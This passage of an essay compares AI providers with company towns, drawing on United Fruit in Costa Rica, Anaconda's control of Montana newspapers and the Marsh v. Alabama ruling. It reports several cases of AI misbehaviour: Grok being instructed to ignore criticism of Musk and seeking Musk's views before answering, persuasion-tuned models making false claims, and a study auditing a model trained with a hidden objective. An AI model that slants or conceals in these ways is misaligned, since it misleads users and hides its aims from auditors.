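The study compares neighbours within Costa Rica, so it cannot show how either group would have lived if many smaller growers had farmed the land. The country also had an elected government and an independent coffee industry. In other countries, the company could call on force. In 1928 the Colombian army killed striking United Fruit workers, and in 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had expropriated company land. Democracy Now! (2007) reports that Chiquita, the company's successor, admitted paying $1.7 million to a Colombian paramilitary group that the US government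 considered terrorist.

Studies of forced labour usually find lasting harm, for example in Peru under the *mita*, the Spanish system of compulsory work in the mines. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten think mobility explains the contrast with Costa Rica, because an employer has little reason to build a school for people who cannot leave.

The economists treat the company as operating in their study area until 1984, but Warner writes that it moved from the Caribbean side to the Pacific in the 1930s, as disease spread and the soil wore out. If production on the Caribbean side did stop for decades, part of the gap in 1973 was already a legacy of the earlier period, and the changes after 1984 are weaker evidence of the effects of closure.

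### Golfito after the company left

Warner's account of Golfito, the company's port and headquarters on the Pacific side, shows what closure meant for residents. In the 1970s the company repaired the streets, collected the rubbish and sent someone within hours to fix a broken light. It paid about $2.10 a day, but housing, water and electricity were free.

The company had been cutting jobs for years before it left. It replaced bananas with African palms, which needed a tenth of the workers, and the banana workforce fell from 6,493 in 1974 to about 3,500 in 1983. In 1984 it announced it would stop operating in the region. Managers blamed low banana prices, poor soil, the cost of shipping through the Panama Canal and a 72-day strike. Warner cites another explanation, that the company wanted to avoid renegotiating its government contract, which ran out in 1988.

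That contract let the company leave when it chose. The company handed over the dock and the main railway line for free, as agreed in 1938, and sold the houses to workers at prices few could afford. Most workers had no pension. The town council took over water and rubbish collection with almost no experience, and sewage ran in the streets. Between 250 and 300 people tried to make a living from fishing, but within a few years only 60 to 80 still did.

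The council repeatedly asked the national government for help. Costa Rica had defaulted on its foreign debt in 1981, and in December 1984 ministers admitted that they had no workable plan for the region. Most former employees moved away.

Golfito's collapse is compatible with the better living standards on former company land. Houses, clinics and education remain after jobs disappear, and a 2011 census of the area misses families who left in 1985. The coffee farms had protected workers who were free to quit by offering them other jobs, but they could not employ a whole town at once, and they did nothing for its water supply.

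### Pikalyovo and the state

The national government had more power to intervene when industry stopped in Pikalyovo, a Russian town of about 22,000 people east of St Petersburg. The town's three plants had been a single works in Soviet times. One made alumina, the raw material for aluminium, from a mining by-product, and passed its residues to the other two, which made cement and soda. After privatisation the plants had different owners, who could not agree on prices. By early 2009 all three plants had stopped, and about 4,500 people were out of work or waiting for wages.

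In May the town lost its hot water because the heating plant, which belonged to the alumina producer, had not paid for its gas. On 2 June several hundred residents blocked a federal highway. Prime Minister Vladimir Putin arrived two days later, scolded the owners on television and made one of them, Oleg Deripaska, sign a supply contract. Workers got about $1.3 million in back pay that day, and the plants restarted.

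Putin could do this because the owners needed the state. A state bank had lent Deripaska's aluminium company $4.5 billion the previous autumn. Costa Rica had no such leverage over United Fruit. But the rescue only brought back Pikalyovo's old employers without adding a new one, and residents had to block a highway to get it.

The case also shows a risk in structural separation. Pullman's factory could run without the company owning the workers' houses, but each plant in Pikalyovo needed another's materials and had nowhere else to get them. Splitting a cloud firm from an AI developer would be safer if each had several possible partners.

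### If an AI provider failed

A government that wanted to keep a failing AI provider open would face much larger bills. OpenAI's expected computing costs of $50 billion for 2026 come to about $137 million a day. Serving existing customers without training new models would cost less but would still need funding.

The likelihood of a failure depends partly on how firms have paid for their data centres. Fortune (2026) compares the AI boom with American railways, which went through three cycles of boom and bust between 1869 and 1896. Spending on railway construction peaked at nearly 5 percent of the economy in the early 1870s. Investors had been reassured that Microsoft, Google and other large firms were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, warned in March that companies were investing trillions of dollars based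 on revenues in the tens of billions. Revenues have risen quickly since then, but the planned investment is still far larger.

In an AI bust, Google and Microsoft could live on their other businesses, but a developer that depends on outside investors may have no other business to fall back on. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that the dominant firms could then absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of US railway track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Similarly, a Brookings essay points out that AT&T, which an antitrust case broke up in the 1980s, has in important respects put itself back together.

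The concentration index gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose five AI providers have 20 percent of the market each, for an index of 2,000, and one of them fails. The result depends on where its customers go:

| What happens to the failed provider | Remaining shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Customers spread evenly among the other four | 4 × 25% | 2,500 |
| One rival buys it and keeps its customers | 40% and 3 × 20% | 2,800 |
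| It publishes its model, and 20 small hosts take over | 4 × 20% and 20 × 1% | 1,620 |

A takeover is the worst of these for competition, but also the most likely, because creditors want the best price and a rival has the most to gain from buying.

AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends acquisitions by arguing that founders start companies, and investors fund them, partly because they hope to sell to a large firm. This argument is reasonable in ordinary times but weaker in a bust, when the founders of a failing company would sell for very little.

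*After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue research that companies stop funding. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written for the Open Markets Institute, Matthew Sherer urges governments to prepare now to refuse bailouts. The economist Sumit Sharma objects to the US government buying stakes in leading AI companies because it would shield investors from their own mistakes and inflate the bubble. A public cloud would avoid that problem if the government paid only what the buildings and chips were worth after the crash. The government would have to act quickly, though, because AI chips go out of date within a few years, while railway track lasted for decades.

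### Open-weight models as an alternative

The coffee farms were useful to banana workers because United Fruit did not own them. Warner notes that small farmers grew most of Costa Rica's coffee, so there was no single rival for the company to buy. Open-weight models have a similar advantage. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people have copies, and a takeover or bankruptcy cannot remove those copies. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be among the useful things left after a bust.

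Running an open-weight model independently is expensive for a small customer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes and need a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs about $17,500 a month. A hospital group or a bank could afford this. A small firm would do better to use a hosting company, which could share the server among 50 customers for about $350 each, plus its own costs and profit. The firm would then depend on the host, but it could move to another host and keep using the same model.

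An alternative can help people who never use it, just as coffee jobs helped workers who stayed on the plantations. Suppose the best closed model is worth $5,000 a month to a business, and a weaker open model is worth $3,500 and costs $500 to run. The open model would leave the business $3,000 better off, so closed providers can charge at most $2,000 before the business switches. Without the open model, they could charge up to $5,000. But if closed models improve until they are worth $9,000 and the open one doesn't, the limit rises to $6,000. Open models a few months behind the frontier give customers some leverage, but only as long as new ones keep being released.

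New open-weight releases depend on a small number of firms, and the strongest recent ones have come from China. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports, so it would not end Chinese open-weight releases. But it would give the government a say over future ones, and people in other countries who rely on them have no vote in that decision.

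### Public computers and public models

Governments can also pay for alternatives themselves. The European Union's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in September 2025, cost about €500 million and has around 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU has also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five much larger AI computing centres. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips. Since 2024, the United States has run a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by technology companies. All of these depend heavily on Nvidia, so they give researchers an alternative to the cloud firms but not to the main chip designer.

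Publicly funded models are cheaper than these machines. Switzerland's Apertus, released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters in its larger version and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. A standard rule is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours for this. At $3 an hour, the final training run would cost about $13 million, not counting staff, data and failed attempts. At the rate of its 2026 computing budget, OpenAI would spend that much in under three hours.

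For that price Switzerland got a model that performed roughly like the open models of a year or so earlier, well short of the frontier. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to give the non-profit Allen Institute for AI $152 million to build fully open models for scientists. Sums like these can maintain a basic service, and the work trains engineers who can build models outside the large companies. Matching the frontier every year would cost far more, and a public model that was not improved would soon give its users little leverage.

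### The safety objection to open release

The main objection to open-weight models is that nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Anyone who has an open model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals and use it in private. The experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox shows this is already a practical concern. It will become more serious as models improve, especially if they can help people make biological weapons.

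Supporters of open release answer that its risks should be measured against what an attacker could already do with closed models, older open ones or a search engine. Open models also trail closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses using the stronger closed models. This second argument is good for software, where a fix can reach users in weeks, but poor for biology, where a vaccine or new protective equipment takes much longer.

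Some of the benefit may be available without publishing the most dangerous models. Businesses that buy software sometimes require the supplier to leave a copy of the code with a third party, which releases it to them if the supplier goes bankrupt. AI providers could similarly deposit their weights with a public computing centre. If a provider failed, the centre would run the model for existing customers and keep its safeguards in place. This would protect customers against a sudden closure like Golfito's. It would do less about prices or terms while the provider was in business, because customers would gain no new alternative until it failed.

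## Anaconda in Montana: a company that owned the press

A copy of an AI model in a public computing centre would keep working if its maker failed, but it would also keep any political slant the maker had built into it. Users might not notice the slant, especially if the model left things out. The Anaconda Copper Mining Company, Montana's dominant business, owned most of the state's main daily newspapers from the late 1920s until 1959. It had used newspapers to attack its opponents for years, but once it owned so many papers, they mostly stopped mentioning those opponents.

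### Newspapers in the copper wars

Marcus Daly began mining copper on a large scale at Butte in the 1880s, and in 1889 he founded a lavish daily, the Anaconda Standard. A rival joked that Daly had spent half of the first $16 million his miners dug up on the paper. In Distinctly Montana's *Montana's Copper Press*, Dennis Swibold, a historian of the state's press, calls it the best Montana newspaper of its time. Daly's enemy William Clark, another mine owner, owned the Butte Miner. The two men used their papers to fight over which town would become the state capital and whether Clark would enter the US Senate.

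State legislators still chose US senators in 1899. One Montana legislator, Fred Whiteside, showed the legislature $30,000 in cash and said Clark's agents had offered it for five votes. Most Montana papers defended Clark and attacked his accusers. *From the sixth floor to the Copper Dome* (Snow, 2003) explains that Clark's side had spent the previous months subsidising newspapers and giving editors free trips to the capital. Clark also threatened to start a competitor to the Great Falls Tribune, and the Tribune's owners sold the paper to him.

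### The shutdown of 1903

Investors connected with Standard Oil bought Daly's company in 1899. Their main opponent was F. Augustus Heinze, a smaller mine owner who used federal mining law to claim much of Butte's ore. Butte's two state judges consistently ruled for him. The company tried to bribe one of the judges and then to blackmail him, but he refused to cooperate.

On 22 October 1903 the company closed all its businesses in Montana except its newspapers. Within a week, four fifths of the state's wage earners were out of work. The company then said it would reopen only if the state passed a law letting either side in a lawsuit remove a judge by alleging bias. Governor Joseph Toole reluctantly called a special session, and the legislature quickly passed the law. The law took away Heinze's main advantage, and in 1906 he sold his mines to the company.

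Here the company gained leverage by threatening to leave, and the threat worked because Montana had few other large employers. In 2023 Meta tried a milder version of this tactic in Canada, blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. Canada, which depended on Meta far less than Montana depended on copper, kept the law.

### From loans to ownership

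After Heinze left, the company sold most of its newspapers. It bought another in 1912 to oppose Joseph Dixon, a progressive senator, and sold it when he lost. From the late 1910s it lent money to struggling dailies, which gave it influence over papers it did not own.

Mining taxes were a sensitive subject. In 1917 a legislative committee reported that mining had nearly twice the gross proceeds of farming, yet paid 8.79 percent of the taxes on the state's industries, while farms paid 32.14 percent. Snow found that the company-owned papers did not publish the report. Louis Levine, an economics professor, argued for higher mining taxes in a study commissioned by the university chancellor. The chancellor came under political pressure and tried to dissuade him from publishing it.

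Dixon became governor in 1921 and took up the same cause. The company's newspapers helped defeat him in 1924, but voters approved a higher tax on mines in the same election. The company apparently concluded that loans gave it too little control and that its editors' crude attacks were causing a backlash. Over the next few years it bought the papers outright.

Clark's son had turned the Butte Miner against Anaconda. Time's *War in Montana* quotes the Miner calling the company's newspapers "the scarlet creatures of Montana journalism". Other members of the Clark family then took the paper away from him, and the company bought it too.

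By 1929 the company controlled eight dailies with 55 to 60 percent of the state's newspaper circulation. They included the Billings Gazette, the Missoulian, the Helena Independent, the Livingston Enterprise and the main papers in Butte. That share understates the company's position, because most readers had only their local daily, and Great Falls was the only city with a major daily the company didn't control.

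Many people suspected that Anaconda owned the papers, but the papers did not report it. In 1951 the company disclosed to federal regulators that it owned all of the Missoulian, 72 percent of the Helena paper and 67 percent of the Gazette. According to Larson's *News management in the company press* (1971), the three papers' readers were first told this in June 1959, in the announcement that the company had sold the papers.

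### How the papers left things out

In the 1928 campaign for governor, the Anaconda Standard wrote that the company's opponent had "all of the dignity of a baboon". Such attacks became rare within a few years. Montanans called the new style "the great gray blanket", because it covered distant countries and local amusements but avoided state politics. Swibold cites a study of editorials from the company's last years as a newspaper owner, which found that less than 3 percent concerned state matters and less than half a percent concerned local ones.

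Don Anderson, who negotiated the purchase of the papers in 1959, described the policy to Freeman (1975) in *Lee Enterprises, Don Anderson Explains Montana Newspapers*. He said the papers never carried stories about mine disasters and named politicians on the company's blacklist only if they were charged with a felony or something similarly bad happened.

Larson counted the election stories that three of the papers ran between 1938 and 1944. In a 1938 contest for two seats on the state supreme court, the papers ran 19 stories about the two candidates the company favoured and two about their rivals. In that year's race for Congress, the Missoulian printed 23 stories favourable to Jacob Thorkelson and none favourable to the sitting congressman, Jerry O'Connell.

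The papers could still attack when an election mattered enough. In 1944 they ran 175 stories about Governor Sam Ford, none critical, and presented his opponent, Leif Erickson, as the favourite of communists. The day before the vote, all three demanded in identical words that Erickson explain why he had ordered campaign postcards from an out-of-state printer.

Omission could also make a true story misleading. That year state regulators ordered Montana Power, an electricity company closely tied to Anaconda, to remove more than $26 million from its accounts. The papers reported a cut in electricity prices without explaining its connection to the regulators' investigation.

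The company rarely had to give orders. Miller, who edited the Livingston Enterprise, began each day by reading the company's Butte paper to see how it had handled controversial subjects. He had learned caution in Helena, where he asked in an editorial whether a gold dredge was good for the town. Headquarters summoned his superior and explained that company papers never questioned any aspect of mining.

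Duane Bowler, whose recollections appear alongside Miller's, once discovered an embezzlement at the county courthouse. Headquarters killed the story because the official involved had done the company a favour years before. Bowler says a young reporter would otherwise have seen little interference, and that coverage declined too slowly for anyone to notice day to day.

Larson could measure what the company's dailies left out or slanted because an independent weekly in Helena, the People's Voice, had printed many of those stories. A reader who saw only the company's papers could not have made that comparison.

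### Did the papers decide elections?

Larson thinks the coverage must have influenced most of the results and may have decided some. Nearly every candidate the papers opposed or ignored in those years lost, but Erickson won a court seat in 1938 even though they ignored him. The company also had money, lobbyists and allies in both parties, so story counts alone cannot show how many votes the newspapers changed. Ford won in 1944 by about 27,000 votes out of 205,000. The papers would have had to persuade about 13,500 people, or 6.6 percent of the voters, to switch to Ford to decide that election.

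Other results suggest the papers' power was limited. Montana repeatedly elected senators whom the company disliked, including Burton Wheeler, James Murray and Mike Mansfield. Some historians have nevertheless described the state as little more than a company possession, while David Emmons has questioned whether the company dominated it at all. Snow argues that the company usually got its way between 1920 and 1959 but needed allies and sometimes lost.

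The papers' silence may have affected which problems people discussed more than whom they elected. Silicosis, a lung disease caused by mine dust, was one of the company's most expensive potential liabilities. According to Bowler, the papers called it "industrial hygiene". Unions tried throughout the late 1940s and the 1950s to get the state's workers' compensation scheme to cover it, but the company and its allies defeated them each time.

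### Why the company sold, and what followed

In June 1959 the company sold the papers to a Midwestern newspaper group that later became Lee Enterprises. No court or legislature forced the sale. Anderson told Freeman that the company had come to see the papers as more trouble than they were worth. The company turned down offers above Lee's $5.7 million because its president wanted a buyer who would "give Montana a good press".

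Snow links the sale to the 1957 death of Cornelius Kelley, the last company leader to have risen through its Montana business. Swibold agrees that Kelley's death mattered, but adds in Distinctly Montana that broadcasting and modern public relations had already made a company-owned press look outdated. By then the company also had huge mines in Chile, so Montana's politics affected less of its business.

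Albert Gaskill, a reporter in Butte at the time, remembered the change as immediate. News critical of Anaconda began to appear on the front page, and the company's friends could no longer call headquarters to keep their names out of the paper. Lee also paid for photographers and training. But many people in Butte still believed that Anaconda controlled the press.

Ownership of the press stayed concentrated. Shepard (1999) reported in *Big Sky's Big Player* that Lee had 65 percent of Montana's daily circulation, more than Anaconda had in 1929. The complaints were now about low pay and thin coverage. The Missoulian had a single reporter to cover all the schools in its area and a university with 12,000 students. But Lee's editors said head office did not dictate their politics, and Lee's Butte paper opposed a state sales tax that the company's management wanted.

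Mountain Outlaw's *An Outlook on Montana's News Landscape* points out that Lee's main business was newspapers. Unlike Anaconda, Lee did not own the mines its reporters wrote about. The sale therefore worked like the structural separation at Pullman, although Anaconda chose to sell. Several AI providers have the same conflict of interest that Anaconda had. Google's model answers questions about the court cases against Google, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions about Musk.

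### Silence in Gary and in an Appalachian valley

Montana's editors often guessed what the company wanted and acted accordingly. Lukes (2021) argues in *Power: A Radical View* that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe. This also makes it hard to prove that such power exists, which two well-known studies of industrial communities tried to do.

Crenson (1971), in *The un-politics of air pollution*, compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several large firms. Crenson found that US Steel had done little in public to block a law. Its reputation was enough, because local politicians expected it to object and avoided the subject. Using interviews with leaders in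 51 American cities, he also found that pollution tended to get less attention where people thought industry was powerful.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that Gary's residents may have cared more about jobs than about clean air. If so, their politicians' inaction fairly reflected what they wanted. Crenson's comparison cannot rule this out. But people in a town with one main employer have more reason to fear for their jobs, so US Steel's position may have partly caused the preference Polsby described.

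Gaventa, in *Power and powerlessness*, studied a valley on the Kentucky-Tennessee border where a British-owned company held most of the land. He wanted to know why people there protested so little despite the inequality. He traced the valley's history from the late nineteenth century to the 1970s through archives, election results and interviews. He concluded that repeated defeats, above all the crushing of miners' protests in the early 1930s, had led people to expect failure. Eventually many stopped raising grievances even when nobody was threatening them, and some came to accept the company's view of their situation.

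The anthropologist James Scott challenged that last step in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He argued that people who depend on the powerful often understand their position but hide their anger because showing it is dangerous. An observer would see the same silence in either case. Scott's explanation better fits the southern Appalachian miners, who joined the union quickly in 1933 once the law protected them.

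The same difficulty arises with AI companies. If a chatbot avoids criticising its maker, outsiders would have trouble telling whether an executive ordered this or staff guessed what the executive would want.

### How many people get news from chatbots

Chatbots had a much smaller share of the news audience in 2025 than Anaconda's newspapers had in Montana. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 countries and territories, found that 7 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, including 15 percent of those under 25. In a Pew Research Center survey that August, 9 percent of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and 75 percent said they never did.

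These figures leave out people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In another Reuters Institute survey that year, 54 percent of respondents across six countries had seen an AI-written answer at the top of their search results in the past week. These answers come with a search engine people already use, so people do not have to choose them as a source.

People also commonly ask chatbots about politics. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimated that 13 percent of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. In their experiment with about 2,900 people, those who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine, so a ban on political answers would take away a useful way to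 learn about politics.

### How far chatbots can shift opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive setup moved them by about 16. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

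Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but also less accurate. In the most persuasive setup, nearly a third of the factual claims were wrong.

Opinions about candidates were harder to change in the United States than in Canada and Poland. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

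In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A model told to promote the theory was about as effective at increasing belief as one told to refute it was at reducing it. But instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to increase belief.

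These experiments measured opinions after a conversation that people had agreed to have, and few tracked how anyone voted. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be more persuasive. Still, the results allow a rough comparison with Montana. If 13 percent of voters ask a chatbot about an election and slanted answers change the votes of 5 percent of them, that is 0.65 percent of all voters, a tenth of what it would have taken to reverse the 1944 result. If every voter used chatbots and all the chatbots had the same slant, the figure would be 5 percent, which would decide many elections.

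### Slant, omission and uniformity

The best-documented cases of deliberate slant involve Grok. In February 2025 users found that its instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation.

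The changes xAI made openly had a broader effect. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok (*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, 2025). By July, updates had moved the chatbot's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although some answers on social issues had moved to the left. In one case, Musk publicly objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day its answer was low birth rates.

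That month users also noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, though none of its visible instructions told it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. Miller had done much the same when he read the Butte paper each morning.

Omission is easiest to see when a model refuses to answer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested Chinese and American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but a fluent answer that leaves out an important fact gives no such warning. Readers of the story about Montana's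 electricity prices had no warning either.

Models from different companies can also resemble each other without anyone planning it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked about 10,000 Americans to judge political answers from 24 models. On most of the 30 questions, people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measured how the answers looked to readers, not whether they were accurate.

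AI models also give similar answers outside politics. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." The likely causes are similar training data and methods. Models from competing companies can converge without the common owner that led Anaconda's papers to run identical editorials.

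### Ways to check the answers

Publishing a model's instructions is the easiest remedy. Anthropic has published the general instructions for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the incident in May 2025. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Outsiders quickly found a recent line in the published instructions telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI deleted the line. But xAI blamed a different set of old instructions that a software update had reactivated for 16 hours. Publishing the instructions helped people investigate, but it did not prevent the problem and may not have revealed the cause. It also cannot reveal a slant that comes from training.

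Testing AI assistants' answers can reveal a slant whatever its origin. In a 2025 study for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions, and found a significant problem in 45 percent. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in finding faults, but they also know the news stories well enough to notice what an answer leaves out.

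AI companies also test models for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions and checks whether it treats both sides equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, Grok 4 96 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent. Grok's high score is compatible with the shift that The New York Times found, because a model can help both sides equally well when asked and still favour one when it answers a direct question.

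The quality of an audit also depends on how much access the auditors have to the model. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Outside assessors already examine some companies' models for safety, and with access like that of the three successful teams, they could also look for political slant.

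Experiments suggest that the old remedy of using several sources works. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that when people heard equally strong arguments from both sides, the effects tended to cancel out. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the belief the first had created. The People's Voice offered Montanans a second view in the 1940s, but far fewer people read it than the dailies.

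Asking a second chatbot may not be enough to check the first one's answer if both learned from the same material. Reading the original reporting is a more independent check, but AI answers give people less reason to do it. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 Americans in March 2025 and found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when it did not. News sites lose income when fewer people visit them, and if enough of them close, readers will have less independent reporting to check the summaries against.

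## Chickasaw, Alabama: free speech on company land

A shipbuilding firm owned the streets of Chickasaw, Alabama, whereas Anaconda's critics in Montana could at least hand out a rival paper on a public street. In 1946 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not punish a woman for distributing religious literature in Chickasaw against the company's wishes. American courts have since refused to extend that ruling to shopping centres or internet platforms, so it offers little help to someone whose AI provider closes their account. Protection for such users would probably have to come from contracts or new laws.

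### An arrest outside the post office

Chickasaw was a suburb of Mobile. The trial record filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (1945) includes a June 1941 deed from the Chickasaw Development Company to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. According to the Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), Gulf owned the houses, streets and sewers, and a block of shops it rented to merchants. The federal government ran a post office there. The town's policeman was a county deputy sheriff on the company's payroll, like the deputies in Logan County. Drivers could enter freely from a public highway 30 feet from the shops, and a stranger could not have told where the company's land began.

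Notices in the shops banned soliciting without written permission. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood on the sidewalk near the post office and offered people religious literature. She was told that she needed a permit and would not get one. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her. An Alabama court convicted her of staying on private property after a warning, an offence that carried a fine of up to $100 and up to three months in jail or at hard labour. The state's appeal court upheld the conviction because Gulf owned the sidewalk and had never legally given it over to public use.

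### Why ownership did not settle the case

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that under earlier decisions an ordinary town could not have banned Marsh's literature from its streets, and that Chickasaw differed only in being owned by a single company. He added that even if Chickasaw's residents had owned all the property, they could not have set up a local government with the power to ban the literature.

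Alabama argued that Gulf could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. Black replied that owners lose some of their control when they open their property to the public for their own advantage. The owner of a private bridge or railway, for example, cannot run it as freely as a farmer runs a farm. He added that people in company towns were citizens who had to make decisions about their community and country, so they needed uncensored information as much as anyone else. He gave freedom of the press and religion more weight than Gulf's property rights.

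Justice Stanley Reed objected in his dissent that the Court had never before let someone stay on private land, against the owner's wishes, to spread religious views. Marsh could have stood on the public highway a few feet away. Reed accepted that company rules were sometimes "galling", but he thought residents should bargain with the owner or ask the legislature for a law. He also thought a state that wanted to give these residents access to ideas had no right to take over private property to do it without paying.

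Reed's point about the highway was reasonable in Marsh's case, but it would have been little help in the Paint Creek coal camps, where only private roads led to the schools and stores. Black's ruling might not have helped there either, because it depended on the town being open to the public. He accepted that Gulf could have closed Chickasaw to outsiders altogether. The ruling also gave residents no vote in how Gulf ran the town and no protection from dismissal or eviction.

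### Shopping centres

The Court at first extended the rule. In 1968 it decided that union members could picket a nonunion grocery store inside a shopping centre near Altoona, Pennsylvania. Justice Thurgood Marshall compared the centre to a town's business district, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Amalgamated Food Employees Union Local 590 v. Logan Valley Plaza* explains. Black, who had written the *Marsh* opinion, dissented. He thought *Marsh* applied only to property with all the features of a town, and the shopping centre had no homes, sewage plant or post office.

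Four years later, in *Lloyd v. Tanner*, the Court ruled against five people who had handed out leaflets against the Vietnam War in a mall in Portland, Oregon. The mall's guards had suggested using the public streets outside, according to the Court's opinion. The majority said the mall's owner had not taken on the powers of a town government. It tried to reconcile this ruling with the 1968 decision by noting that the pickets in that case had a dispute with a store inside the shopping centre and no other reasonable way to reach its customers.

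The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that distinction in 1976, in *Hudgens v. NLRB*. Striking warehouse workers had picketed their employer's shoe shop in a mall near Atlanta. The Court reasoned that if a mall were legally like a town, its owner could not allow or exclude speakers based on their subject. The same rule therefore had to apply to strikers and war protesters. Since the protesters had already lost their case, the strikers had no constitutional right to picket in the mall either.

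The strikers could still rely on federal labour law, which required officials to balance their rights against the owner's. In 1980, in *PruneYard v. Robins*, the Court also let California require a mall to admit people handing out leaflets. States could therefore give speakers a right to use shopping centres even though the Constitution no longer did. This was close to the solution Reed had preferred in 1946.

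### Why *Marsh* does not cover internet platforms

New York requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City chose a non-profit to run those in Manhattan. The non-profit broadcast a film that criticised it, but later suspended the film's makers from all its services (Justia, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, 2019). They sued, claiming it had violated their free-speech rights, and lost by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*).

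The majority held that the First Amendment did not bind the non-profit, because private parties also traditionally provide places for speech. In *Private Publishers Aren't State Actors*, Goldman (2019) quotes the majority's examples of grocery stores with community bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open-mic nights. YouTube had a stronger position than the non-profit because no city had chosen it for any role.

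Prager University, a conservative media group, sued YouTube anyway. YouTube had hidden several dozen of its videos from the roughly 1.5 to 2 percent of users who turned on a filter for mature content, and had stopped advertising on some videos. The group argued that YouTube had opened its property to the public, as Gulf had. Three judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). They said that running a company town is one of very few private activities that count as government, and that YouTube hosted videos but did none of a town's other work, however large its audience.

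The same reasoning would almost certainly defeat a constitutional claim against an AI provider. Judges would consider whether the provider does a government's job, not how much the customer depends on it, so a business that would collapse without a model would have no more constitutional protection than someone who uses it for recipes. The outcome could differ if officials had pressured the provider to close the customer's account, because the government would then be responsible for the decision.

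### Providers' own speech rights

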